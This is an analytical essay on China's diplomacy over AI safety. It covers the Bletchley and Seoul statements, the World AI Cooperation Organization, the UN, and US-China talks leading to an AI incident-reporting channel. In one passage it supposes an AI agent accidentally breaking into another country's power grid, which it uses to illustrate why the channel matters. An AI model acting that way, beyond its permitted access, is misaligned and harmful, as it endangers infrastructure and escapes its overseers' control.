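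Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, named after the English country house where Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed it warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Chinese government has therefore signed a statement that mentions alignment, which Xi has not clearly raised in any published speech. But Britain hosted the summit and led the drafting, so the wording is better evidence of what Beijing could accept than of what it would have written itself.

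The declaration gave the developers of frontier AI a special responsibility to test their models, but set no limits. Other governments went further without China. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies on testing models before and after release. Britain chose the group and did not include China. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement agreeing to work on thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight. Chinese officials attended the meeting but did not sign, apparently by Beijing's choice.

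China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. In that point, China asks countries to build a system for testing AI risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies, much as Xi had told the Politburo to do at home three months earlier. The plan covers misuse but not loss of control, and sets no limits on what developers may build. Most of the other points are about spreading AI through infrastructure, data, common standards and training for developing countries.

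At the same conference a year later, Xi told foreign leaders that AI must always be under human control and that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. In the chair's statement, China asked leading companies for the first time to add "necessary guardrails" to their large models, but left them to decide which guardrails are necessary.

China's offers in Shanghai were more concrete than its requests. China's main planning agency published a plan for AI cooperation with a line on "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South", as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. According to Xinhua, Xi said other countries should help the Global South build its abilities, to avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI".

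### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in DigiChina that China wants to use it to compete with the United States over how the world governs AI. She called it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks Xi is betting that countries that can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere will find a Shanghai-based alternative attractive.

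According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the July conference, most of them in the Global South. A country can be China's partner without joining the organisation, so the number of partners may overstate the number of members. Schaefer said she would not be convinced the effort was gaining traction until a broader range of countries signed up. She added that China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology had not been very successful, though she thought this offer was better than most.

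None of the specialists who discussed the organisation in DigiChina said it could inspect models, set binding rules or punish companies. Members get some practical benefits. For example, the commerce ministry promised members extra help when it proposed controls on AI exports in October.

Costigan thought China's offers would matter to countries without frontier laboratories, which are most of the world. But she doubted Beijing would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. Her example was Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though it calls for respect for other cultures in AI.

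The organisation has a more basic weakness in managing frontier risk. American companies build most of the world's strongest models, and they answer to the US government. Without the United States as a member, the organisation could help its members use AI safely, but it could not set limits for those companies.

### The United Nations and smaller groups

China wants the UN to be the main place where countries agree on AI rules. Its Foreign Ministry repeated this on 15 September 2026, after a reporter asked about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". His wording closely follows the sentence on loss of control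 in Xi's Shanghai speech. The official summaries of the speech had left that sentence out, but within two months diplomats could repeat it.

Guo cited version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before with an updated classification of risks. China evidently wants foreigners to see its domestic guidance as a sign that it takes the dangers seriously.

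The UN suits Beijing partly because every country has a vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority and many have close ties to China. China also wants any rules to rest on "broad consensus", which makes strict ones harder to agree on. Washington is less keen on the UN. At the first official AI talks between the two governments in 2024, the Americans did not endorse a UN-centred approach and seemed wary even of the words "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

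In September 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state called on the UN to set binding red lines for AI. China prefers the UN as a forum, but its own proposals leave out limits of this kind. The Chinese government has no known public position on the appeal. Several senior Chinese scientists have signed calls for red lines, but as individuals.

Beijing is much clearer that it dislikes small groups of countries. When a reporter asked on 16 November 2026 about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), according to Yicai.

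China also stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States did not sign either. Beijing has given no known explanation. It may have disliked joining a small group led by France, or objected to outside testing. It probably had little objection to sharing alerts, since it had already agreed to exchange them with Washington.

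China's support for the UN faced a more direct test two weeks later, when Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

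China had made no known official response by 5 December. The proposal should appeal to Beijing because it would give the UN the central role. But independent oversight could mean outsiders judging Chinese models, which China has not offered in any of its own proposals.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs reports that they issued no joint statement and announced no projects. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

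Analysts disagree about what was wrong with the delegations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both sides relied on generalists from institutions that could not evaluate frontier models. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since the leading Americans knew technology policy well but came from offices in the White House and the State Department that did not test models.

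In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was in effect the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed that AI must not make such decisions by itself. In mid-2026, Asia Society's analysts called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

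The statement covers only the final decision. A president could still order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. Both governments also keep their systems secret, and neither can check the other's.

In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests building on the statement. He would have the two sides break decisions about nuclear weapons into steps, identify the risks of each and agree on red lines, since he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He would also like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and would extend it to other strategic weapons. Britain and France already made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the hardest to persuade.

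### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Geneva channel lapsed after the US presidency changed hands. The next opportunity for talks came when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* notes that Washington issued no similar statement at first.

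Trump sounded undecided, telling Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to put them on while the two countries were competing. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had the narrower aim of agreeing on good practice to keep "non-state actors" from getting the most capable models. Chinese officials share this worry and later cited it as a reason for their own export controls.

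On 1 June, People's Daily published a commentary on the planned talks. It opened positively, but Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) read it as setting terms for cooperation. Those terms probably included lifting some American restrictions on Chinese technology, since Chinese officials had raised the restrictions in Geneva and state media kept bringing them up. In November, for example, a China Daily editorial accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

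Trade negotiators took charge of the new talks. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said they had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said this round of trade talks included the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held a dialogue on AI before, but not under the trade mechanism.

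The arrangement has advantages, since trade officials meet often and have both leaders' attention. Scholars at Fudan University expected it to shift the talks towards export controls and model governance. The drawback is that negotiators may start to treat a safety measure as a concession and ask for chips or lower tariffs in return.

During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

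ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts considered the smaller steps important. The incident channel could be the most useful of these steps. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the victim might mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already running, according to state television's *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026). Neither government is known to have explained which incidents the other must report or how quickly.

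On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and keep it under human control. The readout covers AI in one sentence, between online fraud and Taiwan. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

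The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. This agreement is not in the Chinese readout, and it would go well beyond the nuclear statement. But Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and no known Chinese text confirms either version. Readouts leave out a great deal, so he may be right, but it is too early to count this as a Chinese commitment.

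It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 24 November Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri arguing that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A caption in the piece still described the dialogue as planned for that month. No report of a separate meeting was known by 5 December, though officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

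Even willing governments would find it hard to turn such talks into rules. Asia Society's analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the ability to test models and the power to act on the results belong to different people. China has no institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier risk, and the American centre that tests models cannot block a release. The analysts expect the process to take at least one to two years and to begin with cyber and biological misuse. They think the talks would address loss of control only in the most optimistic case.

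### What American visitors heard about loss of control

Three American specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in late April 2026 to talk about the risk of losing control of AI. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they say they presented at two conferences and met privately with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems, and Kelly described a method borrowed from intelligence agencies for spotting early signs of trouble.

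They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they wrote almost entirely about what they had told their hosts and did not quote or summarise any Chinese replies. Their trip is evidence that Chinese institutions were willing to host Americans who wanted to discuss AI escaping control, but we can learn little from it about how worried the hosts were.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, writing in the same collection as Sun, lists loss of control among the subjects of unofficial talks on AI and security, along with cyberattacks and biology. Her centre and Brookings have held 14 rounds of such talks since October 2019. She says many experts in China and the United States have similar concerns. In relations between the two governments, she worries most that one may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack.

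Her account is credible, but experts who attend these talks are likely to care about AI risk already. The developers Alvin Wang Graylin met in July were much less concerned. An American who meets only Tsinghua professors could easily come away too hopeful.

### Why does Beijing talk about safety?

Xiaomeng Lu links Beijing's new seriousness about frontier risk to the progress of Chinese models. She adds in DigiChina that a country can't lead on AI just by showing off its abilities, and must also engage with the worries that other countries share. She says Beijing now has reason to impress people such as the signatories of the red lines appeal, particularly in markets where Chinese and American companies compete for customers. Her explanation combines concern with self-interest, and she leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

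The dates partly support her. In 2026, as Chinese models improved, Xi applied "loss of control" to AI in a published speech for the first time, and China asked leading companies for guardrails. But Beijing had already called for human control of AI and signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when its models were well behind. Their progress since then can explain why Beijing's language became more specific, but not why it began calling for human control.

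Rebecca Arcesati doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment. She would look for faster technical safety research or tighter regulation as evidence that Xi's speech had made a difference.

Schaefer and Costigan put more weight on influence. Most of China's firm offers, including training, shared science and open models, are to developing countries, and Costigan points out that they are not aimed at officials in Washington. A desire for influence explains the offers well but the warnings less well, since a government that wants customers for its AI has little reason to dwell on how AI could escape control. Still, warnings may be more popular in the Global South than this suggests. According to Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, participants at the November summit there wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

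Beijing resists American dominance in almost everything it says about AI abroad. In 2023 it condemned exclusive groups, and in Shanghai Xi complained about overstretching national security. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Trump wanted AI talks because he feared China was getting ahead. But rivalry with the United States alone does not explain why China keeps asking Washington for coordination, or why it agreed to an incident channel that could embarrass Chinese companies.

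Another possible explanation is that China treated the Geneva talks as it had once treated talks on climate change, as a way for two rivals to cooperate on one subject and so keep the wider relationship steady. Geopolitechs notes that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. On this view, Beijing can value the dialogue even if it achieves nothing on AI.

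In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on AI companies to slow down frontier development. The next Monday, Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). On Tuesday he spoke of preventing AI from getting out of control.

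Beijing's response to the proposed slowdown does not prove that it supports AI safety only in words, as a sceptic might say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security, and Guo may have been responding to that. A slowdown in 2026 would also have kept China behind the United States, so even a government that feared AI might have refused one.

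Beijing is probably sincere about the risks that it can reduce without giving up much. It gains from an early warning when a foreign AI agent goes wrong, and from keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists. There is much less evidence that it would accept a limit on Chinese laboratories, but Washington has not offered to accept a limit on American ones either.
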